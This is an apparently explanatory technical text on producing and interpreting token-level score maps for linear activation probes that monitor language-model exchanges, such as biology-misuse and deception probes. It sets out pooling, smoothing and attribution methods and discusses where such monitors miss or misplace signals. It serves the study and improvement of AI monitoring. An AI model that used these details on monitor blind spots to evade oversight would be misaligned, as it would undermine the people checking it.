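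The language model has to process the exchange in its original form. Chat models receive a conversation in a chat template, a fixed format that uses special tokens to mark the start and end of each speaker's turn. The template often includes a system prompt, which contains developer instructions placed before the user's first message. Because attention is causal, changing the system prompt can change the hidden state at every later token. An analyst who pastes only the suspicious paragraph into the model removes the surrounding context, so the scores may differ from the original ones.

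In short exchanges the template can make up much of the input. Bajwa and Poesio report that it made up 53% of the tokens in a training example for their high-stakes probe. They left these tokens in the model's input but excluded them from pooling, because they were the same in both classes and diluted the signal. The analyst should treat template tokens the same way the deployed probe does. If that probe scores them, the map should include them, since the peak may fall on one.

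If the logs contain the original token sequence, it is better to reuse it than to split the text again. A model sometimes generates a word as two tokens where the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, would produce one, and the hidden states would then differ from the original ones.

The analyst next runs the model over the exchange and saves the hidden states at the probe's layers. For a 3,000-token exchange in Llama 3.1 8B, stored at two bytes per number, the hidden states take about 25 megabytes for one layer and about 790 megabytes for all 32. The scores alone would take almost no space, but saving the hidden states lets the analyst try a second probe without rerunning the model.

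The analyst computes each token's score by applying z = w·h + b at its position. Before interpreting the scores, the analyst should smooth and pool them as the deployed system does and compare the result with the logged score. If the two differ by more than rounding error, the template, the model version or the smoothing is probably wrong.

Each score must then be matched to its place in the text. The score at position t belongs to token t, but a model's prediction at position t is about token t + 1. Code written for predictions shifts everything by one place, so reusing it for scores can easily put them on the wrong tokens. Many tokenisers can report the characters at which each token starts and ends, which is more reliable than searching for the token's text, since the same text may occur many times in a long exchange.

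Long scientific names usually span several tokens, so the token scores must be combined to score the whole name. Suppose *Saccharomyces*, the genus of baker's yeast, becomes four tokens with invented scores of −3.1, −1.0, 0.8 and 2.3. The average is −0.25, which makes the word look harmless, but the highest score is 2.3, which makes it look alarming. The scores rise because the model has the complete name only at the last token. He et al. print whole words such as "sci-fi" in their token maps but do not explain how they combine the token scores.

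The highest fragment score is a reasonable default for display, although it gives long names more chances of a high score than short words. If the map shows each token's contribution to a pooled score, a word's value should be the sum of its fragments' contributions, so that the total still matches the pooled score.

### Token scores in lmprobe

lmprobe is an open-source Python library for building classifiers from a language model's hidden states, and its developers name biological-weapons misuse among the things it should help detect. The setting `inference_pooling="all"` makes it return a result for every token. This toy example trains a probe to separate questions about baking from questions about painting:

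```python
import numpy as np
from lmprobe import Probe

probe = Probe(model=model_name, layers=20,
              train_pooling="mean", inference_pooling="all")
probe.fit(baking_questions, painting_questions)

text = "Can I still use two-year-old yeast?"
p = probe.predict_proba([text])[0, :, 1]
z = np.log(p / (1 - p))
```

`predict_proba` returns probabilities, so the last line takes ln(p/(1 − p)) to undo the sigmoid and recover the raw scores. This works for the library's default classifier, logistic regression, but not for the support vector machine option, which calibrates its probabilities separately, or the ridge option, which has no probabilities. It also fails for extreme scores, because in 32-bit arithmetic any score above about 17 gives a probability of exactly 1.

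The index `[0, :, 1]` selects the first text, all of its tokens, and the class of the first list passed to `fit`. This indexing follows lmprobe's reference page for the `Probe` class, which describes a three-dimensional output. The introductory pages describe a two-dimensional one, so the shape is worth checking first. The documented settings don't include a chat template, so for a real exchange the analyst has to pass in text that already has the template applied.

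lmprobe's *Contrastive Probing*, a guide to training, suggests fitting the probe on the last token and then scoring every token. That is the combination that made Doda's probes exceed the threshold somewhere in every safe XSTest prompt, so the example above trains on the average hidden state instead. This is still a compromise, since it fits only averages, and none of the library's built-in pooling options is a sliding window.

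Another library, steerkit, returns the token strings with their scores, so the analyst doesn't have to align them. Its `score_tokens` function leaves out the constant b and scales the weight vector to length 1. steerkit's *Probes & sweeps* explains that the constant shifts the scores at all positions equally and so doesn't affect their ranking, but warns against comparing the scores of different texts without calibration. Because the constant is left out, zero on a steerkit map does not mark the probe's threshold. When the analyst supplies a reply, the function also drops the user's message by default, so the map would miss a peak there. Setting `include_prompt=True` includes the message.

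Both libraries can save hidden states to disk. *001* (Toast, 2026), a design note for lmprobe, specifies that the library always saves them and looks them up by model name, prompts and layers. If a developer retrains a model and saves it under the same name, this lookup would return the old hidden states. The `invalidate_cache` option forces a fresh run.

### Splitting a score by layer

A multi-layer probe's token score splits into one part per layer plus the constant. In practice the probe usually standardises its inputs first, because layers with large numbers can otherwise dominate. lmprobe does this by default. For each entry of the hidden state it subtracts the training average m and divides by the standard deviation s, so the score becomes

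z = b + Σ wₗ·((hₗ − mₗ)/sₗ), summing over the layers l

An analyst has to apply the same standardisation before multiplying by the weights, or the parts will not add up to z.

Here is an invented split for the token "yeast", together with the average for tokens in harmless text:

| | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Constant | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yeast" | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 2.4 |
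| Average harmless token | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

Layer 20 contributes a lot in the first row, but it adds nearly as much to any harmless token, so the difference from the average is more informative. Almost all of that difference comes from layer 16, though layer 16 didn't necessarily produce the evidence. The split by layer is more useful for comparing tokens, because two tokens with the same score but very different layer patterns may have scored high for different reasons.

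lmprobe's `compute_layer_importance` function answers another question. It measures the size of each layer's weights, which is the same for every text. A layer with large weights can contribute nothing to a particular token.

### Choosing a colour scale

The simplest colour scale uses each token's raw score, with the neutral colour at the threshold and the same range for every text. Probabilities work poorly because they bunch up near 0 and 1. For example, the sigmoid turns scores of both 5 and 10 into probabilities above 0.99.

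A scale that adjusts to each text is riskier. Bajwa and Poesio standardise the values printed on their token maps by the spread within the scored part of the text. This makes small differences easier to see, but some token always gets the strongest colour. In the earlier example about old paint, every score was between −4.5 and −3.7. A scale fitted to that text would show the token "it" in the strongest colour, although its score was far below the threshold.

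Raw scores mean little to a reviewer who doesn't know the probe, so another option is to show how unusual a token's score is in harmless text. It is better to do this by finding the highest score in each harmless exchange and reporting how many exchanges reach the token's score. This gives the reviewer a usable statement, such as "One harmless exchange in 500 has a token this high." The token's percentile among all harmless tokens would overstate the alarm in long texts, because an ordinary 3,000-token exchange would have about three tokens at or above the 99.9th percentile.

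The result depends on which harmless collection the analyst uses. Many ordinary biology terms would probably look extreme compared with everyday chat, while a collection of harmless biology text would show which terms are unusual for the field. Speed matters because the analyst has to score thousands of exchanges. *vLLM-Lens* was 8.1 times as fast as the standard Hugging Face Transformers library in its developers' test, which generated 1,000 completions with a 30-billion-parameter model and saved one layer's hidden states for every token.

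He and colleagues compare each token with harmful exchanges instead. They smooth the token scores and then treat each token's smoothed score as if it were the probe's threshold. The token's value is the share of harmful exchanges that the probe would miss at that threshold:

F(s) = the share of harmful exchanges whose highest smoothed score is below s

Suppose a token in a harmless text has a smoothed score of 1.2, and 30 of 200 harmful exchanges never reach 1.2. The token's value is then 15%. If it is the highest-scoring token in its exchange, a developer who raised the threshold just enough to remove this false alarm would miss 15% of those harmful exchanges. The measure also lets an analyst compare two probes whose raw scores have different ranges.

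Every token that scores below the lowest-scoring harmful exchange gets 0%, so most of a harmless text would be a single colour. The percentages also can't change how the tokens rank, because a higher score never gets a lower percentage.

### Does the measure show "token coverage"?

He and colleagues also read this measure as a sign of token coverage, meaning how many informative tokens a probe responds to. They argue that a keyword-driven probe has a higher miss rate because it gives low scores to informative tokens outside its small set of trigger words. On this reading, a high value indicates that a probe depends on keywords, and a low value indicates that it responds to meaning more broadly.

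The formula doesn't support this reading, because it uses only the highest score in each harmful exchange. Suppose one probe gives a smoothed score of 5 to a single token in each harmful exchange, and another gives that score to fifty tokens in each. The second has far better coverage, but both have the same highest scores and therefore the same F. A useless probe that gave every token in every text the same score would get a perfect 0% for every token, because no exchange's highest score would be below that number.

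The maps are still informative about harmless text. In one of the paper's examples, a novelist wants believable names for invented diseases and suggests "Neo-Ebola". The sliding-window probe flags the text, while He and colleagues' own probe does not. High values at the disease names and low values elsewhere would suggest that the probe is reacting to keywords, but that inference would rest on the pattern across the text, not on how the measure is defined. The researchers chose the examples, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

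Coverage is easy to measure more directly if experts have marked the decisive passages in a set of harmful exchanges. An analyst can then calculate the share of marked tokens that score above the threshold.

### Dividing the exchange's score among tokens

Token scores can explain a flag only together with the pooling rule. The table uses three tokens with invented scores of +3, +1 and −2. The attention probe weights them 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The last column shows how much the exchange's score would fall if pooling left out the first token and the other scores stayed the same.

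| Pooling rule | Exchange score | From +3 | From +1 | From −2 | Fall without the +3 token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 | −0.67 | 1.17 |
| Maximum | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Softmax | 2.73 | 2.63 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 1.88 |
| Attention | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.27 |

The contributions in each row add up to the exchange's score, apart from rounding. Numbers are better than percentages here because one token's contribution can exceed the total. Under the mean, for example, the first token contributes 1.00 to a total of 0.67, or 150%.

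None of the contributions equals the drop in score shown in the last column. The maximum rule attributes the whole score to the first token, but removing that token would lower the score by only 2, because the second token's score would become the maximum. If two tokens tied for the highest score, removing either one would not change the result.

Under softmax pooling, the weights depend on the scores, so raising a token's score can lower the exchange's score even if the token's contribution is positive. The second token, for example, contributes +0.12, but raising its score from 1 to 1.5 would lower the exchange's score from 2.73 to 2.70, because it would shift weight away from the token at +3.

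Under attention pooling, the token with the highest score isn't necessarily the largest contributor, because each score is multiplied by a weight. The weights alone can also mislead, since they are never negative and can't show whether a token pushed the probe's score up or down. Bajwa and Poesio found that their attention probe put 0.38 of its total weight on the answer token in one reply that echoed a user's false belief. That weight shows how heavily the probe drew on the token, but an analyst needs the token's score to know its effect. EleutherAI's *Attention Probes* describes a version with several sets of weights, called heads. The analyst then has to multiply a token's weight by its score in each head and add up the products.

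The result can also depend on whether the sigmoid is applied before or after averaging. lmprobe's `score:mean` option averages probabilities, which gives 0.60 for the three tokens above. Applying the sigmoid to their average raw score gives 0.66. The library's plain `mean` setting averages hidden states, which for a linear probe amounts to averaging raw scores, so the two settings can put the same exchange on different sides of a threshold.

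### Smoothing moves the flag to later words

In use, the sliding-window probes of He and colleagues and of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues keep a running average of the scores and flag the exchange when it passes the threshold. This is an exponential moving average:

sₜ = γzₜ + (1 − γ)sₜ₋₁

At each token, the new score gets weight γ and the previous average gets weight 1 − γ. In the work of He and colleagues, γ is 0.1. A token's score therefore has a weight of 0.1 at that token, 0.09 one token later and 0.081 two tokens later. The latest 22 tokens account for about 90% of the total weight.

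Suppose that harmless tokens score −2 and the threshold is 0. If one token scores +10, the smoothed score rises only to

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8

The exchange isn't flagged, although the token map would show one very bright word. A 16-token mean would give (10 − 15 × 2)/16 = −1.25. A single token would have to score above +18 with the moving average, or above +30 with the 16-token mean, to cross the threshold on its own.

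A run of five tokens at +6 does cross the threshold:

| Token | Raw score | Moving average | 16-token mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text before | −2 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| First at +6 | 6 | −1.20 | −1.50 |
| Second at +6 | 6 | −0.48 | −1.00 |
| Third at +6 | 6 | 0.17 | −0.50 |
| Fourth at +6 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Fifth at +6 | 6 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| First harmless token after | −2 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
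| Second | −2 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Third | −2 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Fourth | −2 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Fifth | −2 | −0.07 | 0.50 |
| Eleventh | −2 | −0.97 | 0.50 |
| Twelfth | −2 | −1.07 | 0.00 |

The moving average passes zero at the third high-scoring token, peaks at the fifth, and stays above zero for the next four tokens, which are harmless. A reviewer who saw only the tokens with a smoothed score above zero would see seven tokens, four of them harmless, and would miss the first two high-scoring ones. The 16-token mean is worse for locating the hazardous text. It highlights the last high-scoring token and the eleven harmless ones after it, all at the same level.

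The flag therefore lags behind the tokens that triggered it, so a token map should show the raw and smoothed scores together, for instance with raw scores as colours on the words and smoothed scores as a line above them. The line shows where and why the system raised the flag, and the colours show which readout positions pushed the line up.

The analyst can also split the smoothed score exactly into contributions from different parts of the text. At the third high-scoring token, the three high scores contribute 0.60, 0.54 and 0.49, and the harmless text before them contributes −1.46, for a total of 0.17. If the logs hold only smoothed scores, the analyst can recover the raw ones using zₜ = (sₜ − 0.9sₜ₋₁)/0.1. This magnifies rounding errors up to 19 times, so smoothed scores rounded to two decimal places give raw scores to within about 0.1.

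Less smoothing would make the flag easier to locate, but it makes detection less accurate. When He and colleagues raised γ from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, detection got steadily worse on both the biology and chemistry tests. With γ at 0.3, the single token scoring +10 in the example would lift the smoothed score to 1.6 and raise a flag by itself.

The result also depends on which scores the moving average runs over. The formula in He and colleagues' main text applies it to scores already averaged over a 16-token window, while their token maps apply it to the raw scores. With both kinds of smoothing, the five tokens at +6 would never raise a flag, because the smoothed score would peak at −0.07, twelve tokens after the last of them. An analyst who uses the wrong version could fail to reproduce a real flag, or find one that the system never raised.

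### One reply under two personas

Even a correctly aligned map of raw scores can colour words that are not themselves the reason for the score. For example, Bajwa and Poesio used a deception probe to score the same reply twice, once after a system prompt describing the assistant as honest and once after one describing it as deceptive. The replies in the dataset are unfinished true statements, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The reply's words were coloured differently in the two versions.

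Only the system prompt had changed, so it must have caused the difference. However, the probe had been trained on pairs of exactly this kind, and it separated new pairs perfectly (AUROC 1.000). One pair of maps from that test shows that context can change the colours, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary text.

Another test by the same researchers has 27 scenarios, each with two system prompts but the same question and answer. In one scenario, a sales assistant assures a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt is polyester. One system prompt makes this true and the other makes it a lie. A classifier given only the answer would have an AUROC of 0.5. The probe, reading hidden states only at the answer's tokens, had an AUROC of 0.974. It may not have detected the lie itself, because the deceptive system prompt also says the assistant gets a high reward for a sale, and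 that wording could affect the score.

In both tests, the probe scored only the reply, and the maps coloured only the tokens it scored. So the system prompt, which contained all the words that differed, had no colour.

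## Tracing a token's score to earlier words

To estimate how much words like those in the two system prompts contribute to a score, an analyst picks one readout position, t, and attributes the score there to the tokens up to and including t. Several methods do this, each assigning a number cⱼ to every source token j. They differ in how much compute they need and in what they hold fixed, and only some produce numbers that add up to the score.

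### How a full stop can carry the topic

Attention adds transformed copies of earlier tokens' hidden states to the residual stream at the current position. Later positions can then read these copies instead of the originals. Over several layers, information about a noun can move to the full stop that ends its sentence, and from there to a pronoun in the next sentence.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) measured this for positive and negative feeling. The researchers changed the information stored at full stops or at the earlier phrase that expressed a preference, and compared the effects on the model's prediction. With no irrelevant text after the phrase, the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrase. The ratio rose to 0.92 with 18 irrelevant tokens and to 1.15 with 22, where the full stops had a larger effect than the phrase.

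How much punctuation matters depends on the model. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) describes setting GPT-2's hidden states to zero at almost every token except full stops and question marks. In layers 7 to 11, the model still answered questions well after this change, but zeroing only the punctuation ruined its performance. In Gemma, punctuation alone was sufficient in only three layers, and it wasn't necessary in any of those three.

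*LLM-Microscope* (2025) tested how well the preceding text can be reconstructed from a token's hidden state. Reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners such as "the" in every model tested, and nouns were among the worst. A token map may therefore be working correctly even when a comma has the highest score.

The same effect makes lists of a probe's "trigger words" hard to interpret. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), the top three words for an employment-scam probe were "priority", "website" and "stopped", all scoring at least 0.96. The paper interprets many such words as related to the category in context. But the words before them may have produced the scores, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

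### Leaving out one word at a time

The most direct method removes a token, runs the model again and records how far the score falls:

cⱼ = z(full text) − z(text without token j)

Changing one token at a time holds only the other words fixed, because the whole model recalculates. A 3,000-token text needs about 3,000 extra runs, and the results for each token generally don't add up to the score.

An invented example shows why. The text is "Yeast dough rises", and the probe reads the last word. "Rises" adds 1 to the score by itself. "Yeast" and "dough" both feed one neuron, a single unit of an MLP, and either word is enough to bring the neuron to its maximum output, which adds 5. With a constant of −3, the score is

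z = −3 + r + 5 × min(1, y + d)

where y, d and r are 1 if "yeast", "dough" and "rises" are present and 0 if a blank replaces them. The full text scores 3 and three blanks score −3, so there is a difference of 6 to explain. Leaving out "yeast" changes nothing, because "dough" still drives the neuron. Leaving out "dough" changes nothing either. The method credits "rises" with 1 and the other two words with 0, although removing both would lower the score by 5. A biology conversation that names its topic ten times could have this problem at every mention.

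Shapley values solve it by averaging each word's effect on the score over every possible order of adding the words one at a time. Here they give 2.5 to "yeast", 2.5 to "dough" and 1 to "rises". But according to *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022), exact values for n inputs depend on n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ score differences, which is 12 for three words and over 10 million for 20. For long texts, an analyst has to estimate the values from a sample of these differences or treat each paragraph as a single input.

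Deleting a word can also break the grammar, and it shifts every later token by one position. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the position but lets the token there take any value. *DeltaTrace* (2026) masks all the tokens under study at once and divides the resulting difference among them. It leaves the rest of the prompt alone, so the template of a chat exchange can stay in place. Both methods explain the probability of a model's response, so an analyst would have to use the probe's score as the target instead.

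### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Gradient methods avoid the separate run for each token. The gradient measures how fast the score changes when the numbers in a token's embedding, its vector before the first layer, change slightly. Gradient times input multiplies the two:

cⱼ = xⱼ · ∂z/∂xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the embedding of token j. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the result for every token. The method uses a linear approximation of the model at the actual text, so the tokens' results add up to the score only in special cases. In the dough example, the neuron is already past the point where its output stops rising, so small changes to "yeast" or "dough" have no effect. The method gives 0, 0 and 1, just as leaving words out does.

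Integrated gradients averages the slope along a path from a baseline x′, such as embeddings made entirely of zeros, to the real text:

cⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂z/∂xⱼ dα, with the slope taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

As α rises from 0 to 1, the words fade in together. The neuron reaches its maximum at α = 0.5, so "yeast" and "dough" each have a slope of 5 for the first half of the path, and each gets 2.5. "Rises" gets 1. The parts add up to 6, the difference between the score and the baseline's score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that the parts always add up to this difference for integrated gradients, given a sufficiently smooth model, and for SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values.

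In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over steps. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes a typical calculation, using 50 steps to explain why a model classifies a prompt as an evaluation or as real use. It then adds up the results within each token to get one number per token. This takes 50 forward and backward runs, regardless of the text's length. The researchers also set the gradients for their own instructions to zero, so the displayed numbers leave out the instructions' contribution.

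Each word's contribution is measured relative to the baseline, so the choice of baseline changes what the numbers mean. A baseline of zeros doesn't correspond to any text, and its score may be high or low for reasons unrelated to biology. Replacing the user's message with neutral filler words, while leaving the chat template unchanged, would give a more meaningful comparison. The analyst should also check that the contributions add up to the difference between the original text's score and the baseline's. If they don't, the calculation probably needs more steps, for instance because the score changes abruptly near the baseline.

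Integrated gradients can produce scores that add up correctly but still point to the wrong words. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tested both gradient methods on conversations that led a model to give unsafe replies. The benchmark defined the responsible passages by deleting text and regenerating the reply. Integrated gradients separated those passages from the rest with an AUROC of 53.3%, and gradient times input with 51.7%, both barely better than chance. The paper's own trained probe reached 94.4%. Gradient times input did better at picking out whole turns of the conversation, where its average precision was 8.4 points below the trained probe's. The researchers suggest that gradients can miss an effect that is spread across a passage or has reached its maximum, as in the dough example. This test used gradients to explain the probability of the model's reply, so the results may not fully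 apply to a probe's score.

### Why the methods agree on hidden states but not on words

Gradient times input, integrated gradients and SHAP give identical results for a linear probe's own inputs, the entries of the hidden state. The score is z = Σ wᵢhᵢ + b, so its slope with respect to entry i is always wᵢ. If mᵢ is the baseline value of that entry, gradient times input, measured from the baseline, gives

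cᵢ = wᵢ(hᵢ − mᵢ)

Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path, and since the slope is constant, the average equals the slope itself. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves this equivalence for linear models with a baseline of zero. Shapley values give the same result, because moving entry i from its baseline to its actual value changes the score by wᵢ(hᵢ − mᵢ), regardless of which other entries have already moved. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) gives the same expression as the SHAP formula for a linear model with independent inputs, where mᵢ is the entry's average value.

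Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used the identity as a check. The three methods ranked the inputs identically for a linear probe, but for a probe with a small neural network, the correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. The rankings also poorly matched the measured effects of changing the model's hidden states, so agreement among methods is weak evidence that any of them is right.

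The identity fails for words because the language model lies between the words and the probe:

z = w·H(x₁, …, xₜ) + b

H stands for everything the model computes up to the probe's layer, and it isn't linear. In particular, attention multiplies a weight that depends on a token's content by the content it copies from that token, so a token can enter the product twice. In an invented example, the score is z = 6ey², where e stands for "eat" and y for "yeast", and both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 in the real text.

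| Method | "eat" | "yeast" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Leaving out one word | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The score rises by 6. Only the last two rows add up to that, and they disagree on how to divide it. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) shows that the two methods would agree on a simple product such as ey. They differ here because "yeast" enters twice. Nothing about the model makes 3 or 4 the correct share, since the score doesn't rise unless both words are present.

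### Attention weights and rollout

Attention weights look like a ready-made answer, since they record how strongly each position draws on each earlier one. A single forward run computes them. But each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights, and information can pass through many layers before it reaches the probe. Attention rollout combines the layers by multiplying their weights:

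R = (½A_L + ½I) × … × (½A₁ + ½I)

Here A₁ to A_L are the attention weights in each layer, averaged over its heads. The identity matrix I represents what the residual stream carries forward unchanged. Row t of R gives each source token's share at position t.

Rollout's shares add up to 1, not to the score, and they can't be negative. Rollout also doesn't account for what the attention heads copy, what the MLPs do or what the probe measures. It would therefore produce the same map for a biology probe and a cookery probe that read the same position and layer.

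*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this problem in which a model predicts "Paris" as the next word after "The capital of France is". Rollout gave 0.35 to the marker that starts the text and 0.13 to each word. Integrated gradients gave 0.84 to "capital" and nothing to "France". The paper's own method gave 8.94 to "capital" and 5.06 to "France".

### TokenScore

Some probes read the outputs of attention heads instead of the residual stream, and for these an exact split is available at almost no cost. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, call it TokenScore. The output of head k at the readout position is

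oₖ = Wₖ Σⱼ aₖⱼvₖⱼ

Here aₖⱼ is the attention weight on token j, vₖⱼ is a vector the head computes from the hidden state at j, and Wₖ is a fixed matrix. The output is already a sum over source tokens. If pₖ holds the probe's weights for head k, the contribution of token j is

cⱼ = Σₖ pₖ · (Wₖaₖⱼvₖⱼ), summing over the heads k

The contributions add up exactly to z − b. One forward run provides everything needed, and the calculation changes nothing in the model. (Popovič and Färber's probe chooses among several classes, so they replace its weights with the difference between the chosen class's weights and a weighted average of the others'. A probe with a single output doesn't need this step.)

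Suppose one head gives three tokens attention weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With a weight of 1, the information copied from each token would add 12, 2 and −0.5 to the score, respectively. Multiplying these values by the attention weights gives contributions of 1.2, 0.6 and −0.3. The first token contributes the most despite receiving the least attention, which a map of attention weights would not show.

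However, TokenScore goes back only one attention step in each layer. The vector vₖⱼ comes from the hidden state at token j, which may already contain information from earlier tokens. If information from "yeast" reached the probe through a comma, TokenScore assigns that contribution to the comma. Each part of the score therefore measures the contribution from a position, not necessarily from the word at that position.

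Popovič and Färber used probes to identify the relation between two names in a sentence, such as "crosses" for a bridge and a river. One probe read the attention heads just before the model produced the second name. On Llama 3.1 8B, with five possible relations, it was right 91.09% of the time. A probe that used only what attention carried from the last token of the first name was right 64.59% of the time, so much of the evidence came from other positions.

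They then asked whether the probe was simply responding to typical words. In a harder test with 16 relations, they calculated which words were typical of each relation from its five training examples and compared these with the TokenScores. The match was weak, with rank correlations averaging between 0.095 and 0.115 across four models. Only 5.3% to 7.7% of the probe's errors showed strong alignment with typical words. The researchers conclude that the probe's decisions don't depend mainly on such words.

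This conclusion may be too strong. Nearly half of the positive TokenScore fell on typical words, and five examples give only a rough idea of which words are typical. TokenScore may also have attributed information from a typical word to a nearby comma, which would lower the correlation. Popovič and Färber caution that the attributions explain the probe's decision, not the language model's internal computation.

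### DePass

Hong and colleagues' method, DePass, keeps track of source tokens through every layer. The name is short for "decomposed forward pass". It stores the hidden state at each position i as a sum of components, one for each source token m:

hᵢ = hᵢ₁ + hᵢ₂ + hᵢ₃ + …

Before the first layer, the only non-zero component at each position is the token's own embedding. The components then pass through the model with its attention weights, normalisation factors and neuron activations fixed at the values they take on the actual text.

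The models Hong and colleagues tested normalise a hidden state by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries and multiplying each entry by a trained number. DePass calculates the root mean square from the whole hidden state and applies the same scaling to every component, so the scaled components, written h̃ᵢₘ, still add up to the scaled hidden state.

In an attention layer, each component travels separately:

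new hᵢₘ = hᵢₘ + Σₖ Σⱼ aₖᵢⱼWₖh̃ⱼₘ

The sums run over heads k and earlier positions j, and Wₖ is the head's combined matrix for copying information. If information from "yeast" has reached a comma and a later position draws on the comma, that information is still in the component for "yeast", so "yeast" gets the credit rather than the comma.

An MLP is harder to divide because its neurons aren't linear. Neuron k multiplies the hidden state by a fixed vector fₖ, turns the result into an activation gₖ, and adds gₖ times another fixed vector uₖ to the residual stream. DePass divides that output with a softmax:

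share of token m = exp(fₖ·h̃ᵢₘ) / Σₙ exp(fₖ·h̃ᵢₙ)

Each component receives its share of gₖuₖ. At the probe's layer, the contribution of source token m is

cₘ = w·hₜₘ

and the contributions add up to w·hₜ, which equals z − b.

In the dough example, suppose the original hidden state of "yeast" would give the neuron an input of 8. A normalisation factor of 0.5 reduces this to 4, and an attention weight of 0.25 reduces it to 1. "Dough" also contributes 1 and "rises" contributes 0, so the softmax shares are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The neuron's output adds 5 to the probe's score, and splitting this by the shares gives the three words 2.11, 2.11 and 0.78. "Rises" also adds 1 to the score directly, for a total of 1.78.

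| Method | "yeast" | "dough" | "rises" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Leaving out one word | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| DePass | 2.11 | 2.11 | 1.78 | 6.00 |

DePass gives "rises" a score of 0.78 for a neuron that the word did nothing to activate, because the softmax always gives every component a positive share. A published example shows the effect in a real model. In "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", the name is two tokens, with DePass scores of 6.16 and 1.27. When Hong and colleagues treated the name as one component, it scored 6.38, and every other word gained between 0.17 and 0.23 because each neuron's output was shared among fewer components.

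The error could be large in a long exchange. Suppose one of 3,000 tokens contributes 3 to a neuron's input and the others contribute nothing. That token's softmax share is e³ / (e³ + 2,999), or less than 1%, and the rest goes to irrelevant tokens. (As written, the formula also gives a share to tokens after the readout position, so an analyst should exclude those.) Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a heuristic and defend it with a test on short factual prompts. Masking the top 10% of tokens changed the probability of the right answer by 80.8% with the softmax rule, and by 59.4% when they divided each neuron's output in proportion to its inputs. That test doesn't show which rule is better for exchanges of thousands of tokens.

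Holding the attention weights fixed also means that DePass gives a word no credit for changing where the model attends. Hong and colleagues call this the method's main gap and say that closing it with their approach would greatly increase the computation. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) proposes a method that works backwards from the output and assigns this credit to both the attending position and the position it attends to. The method drops contributions below a chosen threshold, so those it keeps may not add up exactly to the total.

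Hong and colleagues also applied DePass to individual directions in the hidden state, including one associated with economic topics. In a text that began "In economics, supply and demand", this direction had a value of 7.34 at an "and" near the end, so a token map would have highlighted that "and". DePass traced 4.75 of the value to "economics", 28 tokens earlier, and 1.98 to the nearby word "economic".

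### Masking misleading words with DePass

Hong and colleagues tested DePass on probes for factual accuracy. They gave models a question preceded by a false statement, then removed the words that seemed responsible for a probe's "untruthful" label. If they had removed the right words, the model should answer correctly more often.

The DePass experiment used one linear probe per layer, trained on the last token of truthful and untruthful prompts. It ran the probes on every token, averaged each token's probability of untruthfulness across layers from layer 10 onwards, and marked tokens with an average above 0.5. TACS, an earlier method, removes the marked tokens. DePass traces their scores to source tokens and removes the same number of tokens, choosing those that contributed most.

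CounterFact pairs facts with false alternatives, and the model had to complete a statement. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and the model chose between two answers. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | No false statement | False statement | Masked by direct scores | Masked by DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | 57.52 | 10.16 | 25.68 | 43.13 |
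| Llama-3.1-8B, CounterFact | 60.63 | 3.30 | 16.03 | 59.16 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, CounterFact | 44.04 | 3.51 | 17.75 | 43.32 |
| Qwen2-7B, CounterFact | 39.43 | 6.54 | 23.91 | 29.68 |
| Llama-2-7B, TruthfulQA | 66.10 | 33.05 | 43.57 | 46.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 83.60 | 70.26 | 71.48 | 76.62 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 71.24 | 46.14 | 60.10 | 51.90 |
| Qwen2-7B, TruthfulQA | 77.23 | 47.25 | 68.42 | 64.87 |

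DePass did best on CounterFact for all six models tested, including two larger Llama models not shown here. On Llama-3.1-8B it almost cancelled the effect of the false statement. This is good evidence that the tokens where a probe scores high are often not the tokens responsible for the score. On TruthfulQA, however, direct scores did better than DePass for both Qwen2 models, by about 8 and 4 points. DePass did better for the same two models on CounterFact, so the choice of model alone doesn't explain the exceptions.

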